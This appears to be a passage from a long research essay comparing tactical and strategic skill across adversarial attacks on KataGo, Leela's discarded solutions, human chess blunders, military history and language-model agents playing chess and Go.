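The attack tends to win or lose by a wide margin. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so a human who copies the method also has to secure enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

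### Why more search did not cure it

More search helps KataGo against the attack. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues also took ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win a game it went on to lose. It had chosen a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

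But training against versions of KataGo that searched more deeply taught the adversary to set traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins over KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In wins at ten million visits, where the adversary had had more of this training, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. Because these positions all came from lost games, we can't infer from them how often KataGo would fail at a billion visits. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

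A likely reason is that the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network rates the group as safe until a line reaches the capture, so the search is unlikely to follow that line far enough. The evaluations themselves are wrong, and all in the same direction, so taking more of them doesn't cancel the error. This differs from the artificial games where averaging hid a refutation.

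A separate minimax check for short traps would take little computation in chess but a lot in this Go position. At move 189, at least 173 of the board's 361 points are empty, so looking eight plies ahead would require evaluating about 2 × 173⁴, or 1.8 billion, final positions, even with ideal alpha-beta pruning.

### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games began from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and the adversary's win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

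Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chosen positions (KataGo, December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on chosen positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
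| Training on chosen positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives the adversary two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The error is odd because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids.

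For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved program. With at least a little search, the final program beat every attacker it had trained against, but it did not beat the next one. Human players would hardly notice the differences between successive attacks, since the same defence works against all of them. The program seems to have learned particular shapes without learning the general rule about liberties.

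The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. The team therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does, but they haven't tested this.

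The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training against them. But the defender has to guard against every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The 56% result therefore doesn't settle how a version from 2026 would fare.

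### Ladders and other simple failures

Developers had already found that strong Go programs could fail at things beginners learn. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* notes that it often mishandled ladders. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, many programs have this problem, especially early in training or with little search, but sometimes even with thousands of playouts per move.

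Wu solved the ladder problem in KataGo with a hand-written routine that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. Another routine counts liberties, because programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured. Developers can only write such routines for weaknesses that somebody has already found. KataGo's network misjudged the circular groups even though it was receiving liberty counts.

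KataGo can also fail without an adversarial opponent. The researchers built a position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still separate. Once all the columns are connected, Black can capture a large white group. When KataGo played this position against itself, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the rule is hard for KataGo because one mistake in a long sequence loses the game.

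### Chess without search

A chess program that chooses moves with a network alone has no search to correct its tactical errors. The grandmaster-level system mentioned earlier works this way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to produce 15.3 billion estimates, covering the value of every legal move in positions from ten million human games. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

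In fast games on the website Lichess, the chess program built by Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. A chess master who looked at its play noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. This observation is anecdotal, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap could also arise because humans resign lost positions that programs play on, and because the two ratings come from largely separate pools of players.

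The first of these matters because the network struggled to finish won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five. The program could begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and eventually draw or lose. The team fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were winning, so the player on Lichess did use some search.

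Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs and tested each on 10,000 chess puzzles, which have a single clearly winning line:

| Program | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero | 400 iterations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 iterations | 2858 | 99.6% |

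The first two programs were equally strong in the tournament, but Leela's network failed about two and a half times as many puzzles as the other. The comparison is rough, because the programs differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they receive as input. Still, it suggests that programs with equal ratings can differ in tactical skill. With 400 iterations of search, Leela's failures fell from 11.4% of puzzles to 0.4%.

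### Solutions that Leela's network finds and discards

Leela sometimes fails a puzzle even though it found the winning move partway through its computation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the same move-choosing network layer by layer. The researchers passed the intermediate result from each of its 15 layers through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. The paper calls these "forgotten puzzles".

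The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They included a puzzle only if the network, given the right first move, would have played the rest of the solution correctly. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues first checked whether the network was still looking ahead in these positions. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that the network represents future moves internally and passes information about the third move of a line back to the first. Sandmann's team cut the single connection that carries this information. In one mate-in-two position, this lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Lookahead was therefore still raising the probability of the correct move, but not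 enough for the network to choose it.

They then measured what each layer tends to favour, using terms from an old handwritten Stockfish evaluation such as king safety and threats. For a term c, a layer's preference is the average change in c that its choice of moves would bring about:

Δc = sum over moves m of π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer assigns to move m. Earlier layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

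To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the team altered activity in the network's second-to-last layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the explanation than they first appear. In the general set, the change recovered 62.4% of forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519, these rates imply roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved, so almost half of the gains came from the latter group. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles in general, since the winning move is so often a sacrifice. The experiment shows that caution contributes to the failures, but not that it caused the network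 to discard each forgotten solution.

The caution is also useful. Although the last layer does most of the discarding, it raises the network's rating in the team's tournament from 1,670 to 2,268. By the usual rating formula, the full network should score about 97% against a version that stops one layer earlier. Preferring safe moves is good judgement in most positions but causes tactical errors in a few. In KataGo's case, a little extra caution would have saved the group, so neither more nor less caution is a general remedy.

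Leela makes few of these errors in normal use because it searches. When the researchers ran the search that generates the network's training data, it ranked the correct move first in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The network's low rating of that move only makes the search take longer to find it.

### Evaluation can fail tactically

These cases don't fit chess programmers' habit of equating search with tactics and evaluation with strategy. KataGo's worst known tactical failure comes from its evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer solves 95.4% of tactical puzzles by evaluation alone. Leela's network looks ahead somewhat without search, but its learned preferences then outweigh the result.

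Even a purely tactical program can misevaluate positions. The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* use a network trained only to judge whether groups survive. The network misjudged rare patterns, and in one problem its value estimates were wrong for the first two moves of the solution and correct from the third.

"Evaluation" also has more than one component. In 97.0% of Leela's forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that estimates values rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. The error was in the part that proposes moves. In KataGo, the value estimates themselves were wrong. Varying how much a program searches can therefore help locate a fault, but it doesn't show whether the fault is tactical or strategic. To determine that, a tester has to examine the positions in which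 the program fails and ask whether it misjudged a bounded conflict or the value of the rest of the game.

### Does a weakness matter if only an attacker finds it?

One can object that the attacks on KataGo reveal little about its ordinary play. Nobody can play perfectly in a game as large as Go, so an attacker with enough training will always find some way to win. Circular groups are also very rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019. The objection is right about predicting KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, for which its rating is the better guide.

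A rare weakness still matters when the opponent can choose where to attack. Suppose a dangerous position arises in one ordinary game in 10,000, and the program loses 90% of the games in which it does. Ordinary opponents would gain fewer than one win per 10,000 games from this weakness, but an opponent who could bring about the position in every game would win 90% of the time. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games show that this is a realistic possibility in Go.

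How much this matters elsewhere depends on what the attacker needs. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its training took more than 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor. Pelrine needed only the game records to learn how to beat a bot without access to its network. So a weakness takes a lot of computation to discover but little effort to reuse, even against closed programs that resemble an open one. When an opponent meets an agent only once and has no copy to practise on or records to study, the agent's ordinary error rate is more relevant.

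## Do the two skills come apart in people and armies?

Strong human players also lose to very short sequences of moves, even when nobody has trained against a copy of them. In 1956 Tigran Petrosian reached a winning position against David Bronstein in Amsterdam, at the tournament that chose the next challenger for the world chess title. Petrosian was known for solid play and held the title from 1963 to 1969. The full score in ChessBase's *Blunders in chess* (2006) shows Bronstein moving the same knight seven times in a row, with the seventh move attacking Petrosian's queen. Petrosian moved a knight instead of saving his queen. Bronstein took the queen, and Petrosian resigned.

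Petrosian was not short of time. FIDE's *Candidates 1956*, an account by the international chess federation, says he was in total control and Bronstein had only seconds left. The account also says Black's king captured the queen, which must be a misprint, because the king was in the far corner.

Fifty years later the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, overlooked that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him in one move. ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) gives the moves. Kramnik had the better position at move 33 and captured a rook, apparently because he thought he could then win by offering to exchange queens. The capture allowed Deep Fritz to force a draw. Kramnik still had half an hour left when he offered the exchange on the next move, and Deep Fritz gave checkmate instead.

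So the same oversight seems to have hurt him twice. He missed the mate three plies after the capture, which made a bad plan look like a winning one.

In ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006), Kramnik says that he felt well, had worked out this line as early as move 29 and had rechecked it after every move since. If five such checks were independent and each had a 90% chance of revealing the mate, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times. The checks were clearly not independent, and Kramnik was probably repeating one error, as KataGo does when it searches longer with the same faulty evaluation.

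The trainer Alexander Roshal suggested that Kramnik missed the mate because the pattern is rare. A knight on the back rank protected the mating queen, and Roshal was sure that Kramnik would have seen the threat instantly if the knight had been on a more usual square. John-Paul Wallace, an international master who wrote to ChessBase, thought it mattered more that the knight had just recaptured a rook, so its move already seemed to have a purpose. We can't tell from one game which explanation is right, but showing players the same mate with and without the capture could test them.

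### What two blunders can establish

Petrosian's and Kramnik's games show that an excellent strategist can make a catastrophic tactical error. They don't show that either man was worse at tactics than at strategy, since even a superb tactician will occasionally err over thousands of decisions. Petrosian may have been having a bad spell, since he also missed wins in each of the next two rounds, according to Russell Enterprises' *In Honor of Iron Tigran*.

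Famous cases also don't show how common such errors are, because people collect them for being extraordinary. One ChessBase reader searched the games of the 14 world champions up to Kramnik and found only one serious tournament game before the Deep Fritz game in which a reigning champion was checkmated, a loss by Max Euwe in 1937. But strong players usually resign before mate, so this count misses most of their losing oversights. Estimating the frequency of such errors requires a large set of decisions, including uneventful ones, and a reliable way to tell which were wrong.

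### Chess errors against perfect play

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied human error in chess endgames in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. Computers have solved every position with up to six pieces by backward induction, and tables list the result of each with best play. The researchers took such positions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and about one million international tournament games. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded lost positions, where such a blunder is impossible, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

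Their main measure of difficulty is the "blunder potential" β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player who moved at random would blunder at exactly this rate. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits their results:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6.3% for amateurs and 1.0% for tournament players. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 37.5% and 8.3%.

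A dangerous position can therefore matter more than a large difference in skill. Tournament players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were wrong than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were wrong.

The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves from the amateur games. They also repeated the test within each of 25 common positions:

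| Information given to the program | Accuracy across many positions | Average accuracy within one exact position |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| Ratings | 55% | 62% |
| Difficulty of the position | 75% | Same for every case |
| Everything | 75% | 63% |

Anderson and colleagues show that a single blunder is weak evidence about the player who made it. Skill still matters, because small differences in error rate add up over a game. A player who errs on 1% of difficult decisions gets through 30 of them without an error 74% of the time, while one who errs on 3% does so only 40% of the time.

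In three-minute games, the blunder rate barely changes with the time remaining until the last ten seconds, when it rises sharply. Players who spend longer on a move blunder more often, even in the same position, presumably because they think longest when they don't know what to do.

The researchers also found that in positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when the opponent's replies to the blunders were easy to get wrong. Humans, like Monte Carlo tree search, thus seem somewhat prone to choosing moves that most replies fail to punish. But in positions with only one blunder, the relationship reversed, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

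They also found, surprisingly, that stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in several of the most common positions. In the examples given, the player had a forced win and could at worst draw, so there was nothing to gain from taking a deliberate risk. If a single ability governed every decision, blunder rates should fall with rating in every position. Strong players may have a habit that usually helps them but misleads them in these positions, much as Leela's usually sound caution made it discard sacrifices.

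These data don't separate tactics from strategy. The tables show that a move gave away a win, but the win might have required a three-move trick or a fifty-move plan. Separating the two would require sorting the blunders by the length of the refutation, or by whether the player misjudged a limited fight or the ending it led to.

### Error rates in Go

A similar study of Go shows how a strategic choice can be mistaken for a tactical error. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) compared 200 professional games played since 2016 with 200 from computer tournaments, whose entrants ranged from amateur to superhuman strength. They counted a move as an error if KataGo rated it more than three points worse than the best move in a 1,000-visit search.

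| Positions counted | Professionals' error rate | Programs' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Contested only | 4.4% | 2.1% |

Over whole games, the programs seem to make four times as many errors as the professionals, and late in the game more than a quarter of their moves count as errors. Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons. Many programs maximise their chance of winning rather than their margin, so they give up points to remove risk when they are far ahead. Programs that are far behind often try hopeless invasions in positions where a human professional would have resigned.

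The first of these is good strategy. A program that gives up five points to settle its last weak group loses locally but makes its win safer. The second is mostly bad play with nothing at stake. The researchers didn't measure the two separately, so we don't know how much of the 21% comes from sensible caution.

To remove both effects, the researchers followed each game only until one side had more than a 90% chance of winning. In these contested positions, the professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in moves 80 to 150 and approached 15% in moves 170 to 190. The programs' error rate stayed low throughout. The researchers suggest that growing complexity, fatigue and time pressure may explain the rise in the professionals' errors.

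The comparison probably makes the programs look better than they are. Their games were often mismatched and decided early, so a larger share of their counted moves comes from the opening, where professionals also make few errors. Few program games were left for the later comparison. KataGo is also likely to agree more often with programs built like it, and its evaluations can be badly wrong, as the circular groups show.

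### Choosing positions one can handle

If errors depend so much on the position, a strategist can make fewer tactical errors by avoiding positions where they are likely. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) found in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* that grandmasters simplify sooner than top programs, which keep more pieces and more mutual threats on the board for longer.

Go professionals have partly moved the other way. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled groups and areas on the board depend on one another. In professional games, this interdependence began to rise around 2008 and rose sharply after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. The researchers suggest that professionals learned from programs to leave more fights unresolved but still handle the complications less well than programs do.

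These choices make the two skills hard to separate in ordinary results. A weak tactician with good strategic judgement may avoid complicated fights and so blunder less often than a strong tactician who seeks them out. A fair comparison requires giving both players the same positions.

### Passing tests and failing errands

In *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three people with damage to the brain's frontal lobes. All three did well on ordinary tests of abilities such as intelligence and language, but had great trouble organising their daily lives.

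Shallice and Burgess sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of errands. They had to buy several small items, find out some information and be at a certain place at a set time, while following rules such as not entering a shop without buying something. Each errand was easy, but the patients worked inefficiently and broke more rules than healthy people given the same list. In a second test, they had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks, and they tended to spend too long on some and neglect others.

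An ordinary test resembles a local contest because the examiner sets one problem, says when to begin and defines success. The errands required the patients to decide what to do next and when to stop, which is closer to strategy. The comparison is loose because the patients had no opponent and the ordinary tests didn't measure skill at winning fights.

These three patients also provide evidence in only one direction, and the errands may simply have been harder than the ordinary, bounded tests. A double dissociation would require other patients who manage the errands well but fail those tests.

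### Armies at four levels

The two skills can separate more easily in an organisation than in a person, because different people make its strategic and tactical decisions. *Military Effectiveness* (1988), three volumes edited by the historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, assesses the armed forces of seven powers in the two world wars and the years between. The contributors judged each power's forces at four levels: political (getting money, people and equipment from the state), strategic (using force for national goals), operational (conducting campaigns) and tactical (fighting).

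Germany is the clearest case of uneven performance. Its army fought very well in both world wars, while its leaders took on coalitions with far greater resources. Britain in the Second World War is often cited as the opposite case, with a sound coalition strategy and an army that often fought less well than the Germans. Together, the two cases suggest a double dissociation, in which each skill can be strong without the other, but the comparison is limited because the countries had different resources, allies and enemies. Historians also know who won, and may judge the winner's strategy too kindly as a result. For the same reasons, they often dispute the causes of defeat.

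Even if an army can be good at tactics and bad at strategy, or the reverse, that wouldn't show that a single mind can be, because different people in an army may be responsible for each. The officers who trained German infantry, for example, didn't decide to declare war on the United States.

Millett and Murray concluded that armies can correct mistakes in tactics and operations, but that political and strategic mistakes last. This is plausible for the wars they studied. An industrial power that lost a battle could usually raise new divisions and change its training, but better infantry tactics couldn't undo the mistake of making another country an enemy.

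Tactical mistakes can't always be corrected later. Kramnik couldn't correct his after he was checkmated, and the same can happen in war. In 405 BC, near the end of the long war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenian fleet of about 180 ships lay on an open beach at Aegospotami, across the strait from the Spartans. The Greek historian Xenophon describes how the crews went off each day to look for food. On the fifth day the Spartan commander Lysander attacked while they were scattered and captured nearly every ship. Athens couldn't afford another fleet, lost control of its grain route and surrendered the following spring.

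In a counterexample from the same war, Athens had lost another great fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, after an expedition often cited as a strategic mistake. It still had a financial reserve, built new ships and fought on for nine years. Whether a side can recover from a mistake therefore depends on what it has left. It can usually recover from a tactical error if earlier strategy has kept something in reserve, but not if everything depends on one contest.

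### Why skill at one need not transfer

In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, argues that a good research record is at most moderate evidence of good strategic judgement. He noticed that audiences trusted his views on the long-term course of AI because he was good at research. He argues that researchers soon learn from experiments which of their ideas were wrong, while someone thinking about the distant future has to rely on past trends and analogies, and may hold a bad view for years without seeing evidence against it. He adds that strategy also requires knowledge of subjects such as politics and economics, which research doesn't teach.

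This argument rests on experience, without data, and research skill isn't the same as tactical skill. But the reasoning carries over to war, given Gray's point that strategic mistakes take longer to show than tactical ones. That would help explain why some armies fight well in badly chosen wars. It also implies that the gap between the two skills should narrow where people get quick feedback on their strategic judgement, as Go professionals now can by checking every move against a program.

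The explanation is less helpful for Petrosian and Kramnik, who failed at tactics, the skill for which chess gives the most feedback. But tactical feedback, though plentiful on average, may be scarce for a particular pattern. If Roshal was right, Kramnik had seen very few mates of that kind, just as KataGo had encountered few circular groups. Scarce feedback could also explain the endgames in which stronger players did worse, since a player who lets a forced win slip into a draw may not find out that there was a win.

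## Do the two skills come apart in language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a situation, reasons in text and chooses actions, often using notes and code. In one respect it resembles an army more than a chess player, because different parts of it can write the plan and pick the move. Such an agent could state a good plan and then make a move that defeats it.

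### A rule that the opening book ignored

Strategic and tactical skill diverged in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in an experiment by Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Agent Plasticity*. They tested how well eight models learn from playing chess against weakened versions of Stockfish. The models' weights stayed fixed and each game began with no memory of earlier ones, but each model could keep a library of notes and Python programs. After each of 20 rounds of 16 training games, the model reviewed the games and Stockfish's rating of each of its moves, then revised the library. The researchers also scored each version of the library on games that the model never reviewed.

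From the fifth version on, GPT-5.5's notes and code included a rule against an early knight capture of the pawn on e5 if the opponent could take the knight back. But the library also contained an opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, which the program consulted before it ran the checks. In the final version, the program still played the forbidden capture from the book on move 6 of one game, which GPT-5.5 lost. Stockfish evaluated the move as a loss of 263 centipawns, equivalent to about 2.6 pawns.

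The agent kept adding rules against this capture but kept making the same mistake. GPT-5.5 had the relevant tactical knowledge, since it had written the rule, but the component that chose the move never used it. Leela's network fails in a similar way when it finds a winning move and then discards it.

This example shows a gap between knowing what to do and doing it, which can occur in strategy as easily as in tactics. A move defeated a good plan, but "Don't capture a defended pawn with your knight" is itself a tactical rule, so this isn't a case of strong strategy defeated by weak tactics.

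### Advice that agents write and don't follow

GPT-5.5's case could be unusual. To estimate how often agents ignore their own libraries, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the game logs and judge whether the agent had used any relevant note or program at each move. GPT-5.6 Luna used none at about 98% of the chess moves where it had something relevant. The figure was 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for GPT-5.5. For the other four models, including the three that improved most, it was 2–6%.

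Those four models made about 0.16 identifiable errors per relevant move, against 0.38 for the rest. But between 83% and 99% of their remaining errors in games outside training happened while they were using a relevant note or program, so failing to use one can't explain most of these errors. The comparison between the two groups is also observational, and a stronger model may both write better programs and remember to use them.

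Following a plan can be just as harmful, as it was for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could call its model only 64 times per game, and an unfinished game counted as a loss. To save calls, Luna's final notes included an instruction to copy the first move on the list of legal moves without comparing options. In one game Luna did this on every move, giving away a knight on move 3 and allowing checkmate in one on move 13. Luna still ran out of calls in some games.

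A result from Go bears more directly on local versus overall success. On a 5×5 board, the share of relevant moves on which Claude Opus 4.8 used its library without any identifiable error rose from about 60% to 93%. Meanwhile, its win rate fell from 40% before it had learned anything to 10–25% in the last six rounds. Each win rate comes from only 20 games, so the starting figure has a standard error of about 11 points, but all six later rates were lower. One possible explanation is that most moves don't decide a game, so an agent can improve on those while still getting the critical ones wrong. Another is that the method for identifying errors missed the ones that mattered.

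### Separating the plan from its execution

In a real game, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) removed the first possibility by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to every word in a list. At every turn, it got some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge.

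Even models that did single steps almost perfectly eventually lost the total. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement that barely changes a model's score on a short test can therefore let it complete a task ten times as long.

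The steps were not independent, though. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors of their own. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided it. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could execute more than 1,000 steps.

Some failures that look like poor planning over a long task may therefore be failures of execution. But tactical competence requires more than this kind of execution. Adding numbers involves no opponent, and a tactician has to find the winning moves rather than be given them.

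### Local fights on a Go board

Life-and-death problems in Go are a purer test of tactics, because each covers one bounded fight. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 600 such problems. In one version the model chose the first move from four options, and in the other it had to find the move itself. Bai and colleagues also ran KataGo, the Go program whose network misjudges circular groups, on the same problems with 200 search visits. They also ran a Monte Carlo tree search with no network to guide it.

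| Percentage solved | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 1.8 |
| Tree search, no network | 33.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| KataGo | 97.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 43.0 |

Some problems have more than one right answer among the options, so a random choice would be correct about 27% of the time. Most of the models therefore did little better than guessing on the hard problems, even with options. Bai and colleagues think the scores with options suggest that models know something about good shapes and fail mainly at searching. That is plausible for the easy problems, but the scores on the hard ones give it little support.

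They also conclude that language models lag far behind KataGo. On the easy problems without options, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65% and KataGo 49%. KataGo probably isn't worse at these fights, since it solved 97% when it had options. Without them, it could play anywhere on a mostly empty board, and it plays to win the whole game rather than the marked fight. Some of its "errors" may therefore be good moves elsewhere, which the test scores the same way as tactical mistakes.

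The researchers read a selection of the language models' wrong answers and attributed most of them to errors in search. The model never seriously examined the right move, accepted a line because it overlooked the opponent's best reply, or abandoned a line that was working. Other models lost track of which stones were on the board partway through a sequence. Misreading the initial position was less common.

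The researchers also converted each model's visible reasoning into a tree of the moves it had considered. On hard problems with no options to choose from, 92% of the positions in Kimi-K2.5's trees followed a wrong first move. With four options, the figure was 72%, and splitting effort equally among one right move and three wrong ones would give 75%. So Kimi hardly favoured the right move even when it was listed. These trees cover only what a model writes down, which may differ from how it reaches its answer, and Google's models show only summaries of their reasoning.

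In a smaller test, the models were given the same problems with the board rotated by 180 degrees, which doesn't change the fight. They gave the equivalent answer only 60% of the time. Each model saw only 10 problems, but the inconsistency suggests that they lack a reliable method for reading out a fight.

### A lead lost in forty moves

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a language model called LoGos to play Go while explaining its moves. They started from an open model, trained it on ten million positions that the Go program KataGo had analysed, and then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly. On 1,000 test positions, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models they compared, did so 34.3% of the time.

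In one game against Golaxy, a Go program that plays at about the level of a mid-ranking professional, LoGos held a clear advantage for 160 moves and lost it within the next 40. The errors that Ma and colleagues analyse are strategic, although losing a lead this way may suggest a strong strategist missing a tactic. After Black played at H8, LoGos wrote that it had to respond to the challenge there, but KataGo rated a move in another part of the board more highly. In a second position, LoGos again misjudged the value of the rest of the board, answering locally when a larger gain was available elsewhere.

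The cause seems to have been that LoGos lost track of the board, rather than a weakness in strategy or tactics. An agent that loses track of the board can make either kind of error, depending on the position. LoGos received only a list of moves and had to work out the position from it, and its accuracy fell as games grew longer. When the researchers also supplied a grid showing every stone and retrained the model, its accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves. They measured this on single positions and don't report whether LoGos then kept its leads in full games.

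The LoGos results are also a reason to be cautious about relying on stated plans. Strong amateur players graded 226 of the model's answers and judged the move correct in 218. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, 121 were right, 37 were wrong and 60 were ambiguous. A model that can give a wrong reason for a good move can presumably also give a good reason for a bad one, even if that reason had little influence on its choice. A sound plan followed by a bad move is therefore weaker evidence of strategic skill than it seems.

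Bai and colleagues tried LoGos on one of their life-and-death problems, and it suggested a move elsewhere on the board and discussed the general situation. One unscored problem, in a format LoGos wasn't trained on, can't establish that a model can play well over the whole board but be unable to solve small fights.

### Giving the tactics to code

Language models were poor at chess as recently as 2025. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, played more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like an average amateur. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this for the best models, since o3 could name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly.

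Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of weak strategic reasoning, but the games don't isolate strategy. Some models lost to a player that moved at random, mainly because they forfeited by answering in the wrong format or choosing illegal moves, which has nothing to do with judging positions.

The newer models in the experiment by Singh and colleagues often dealt with their tactical weakness by writing a program. GPT-5.6 Sol at first chose its moves by hand. In one early game it used only 44 tokens, or roughly 30 words, on a queen move that lost a pawn and then a knight. It soon wrote its own chess engine, and by the eighteenth version of its library the engine chose every move and won a game by checkmate. In its notes, the agent blamed its earlier losses on ad hoc play that left pieces open to capture and allowed one-move mates. The engine rejects any move that allows mate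 in one, unless every move does.

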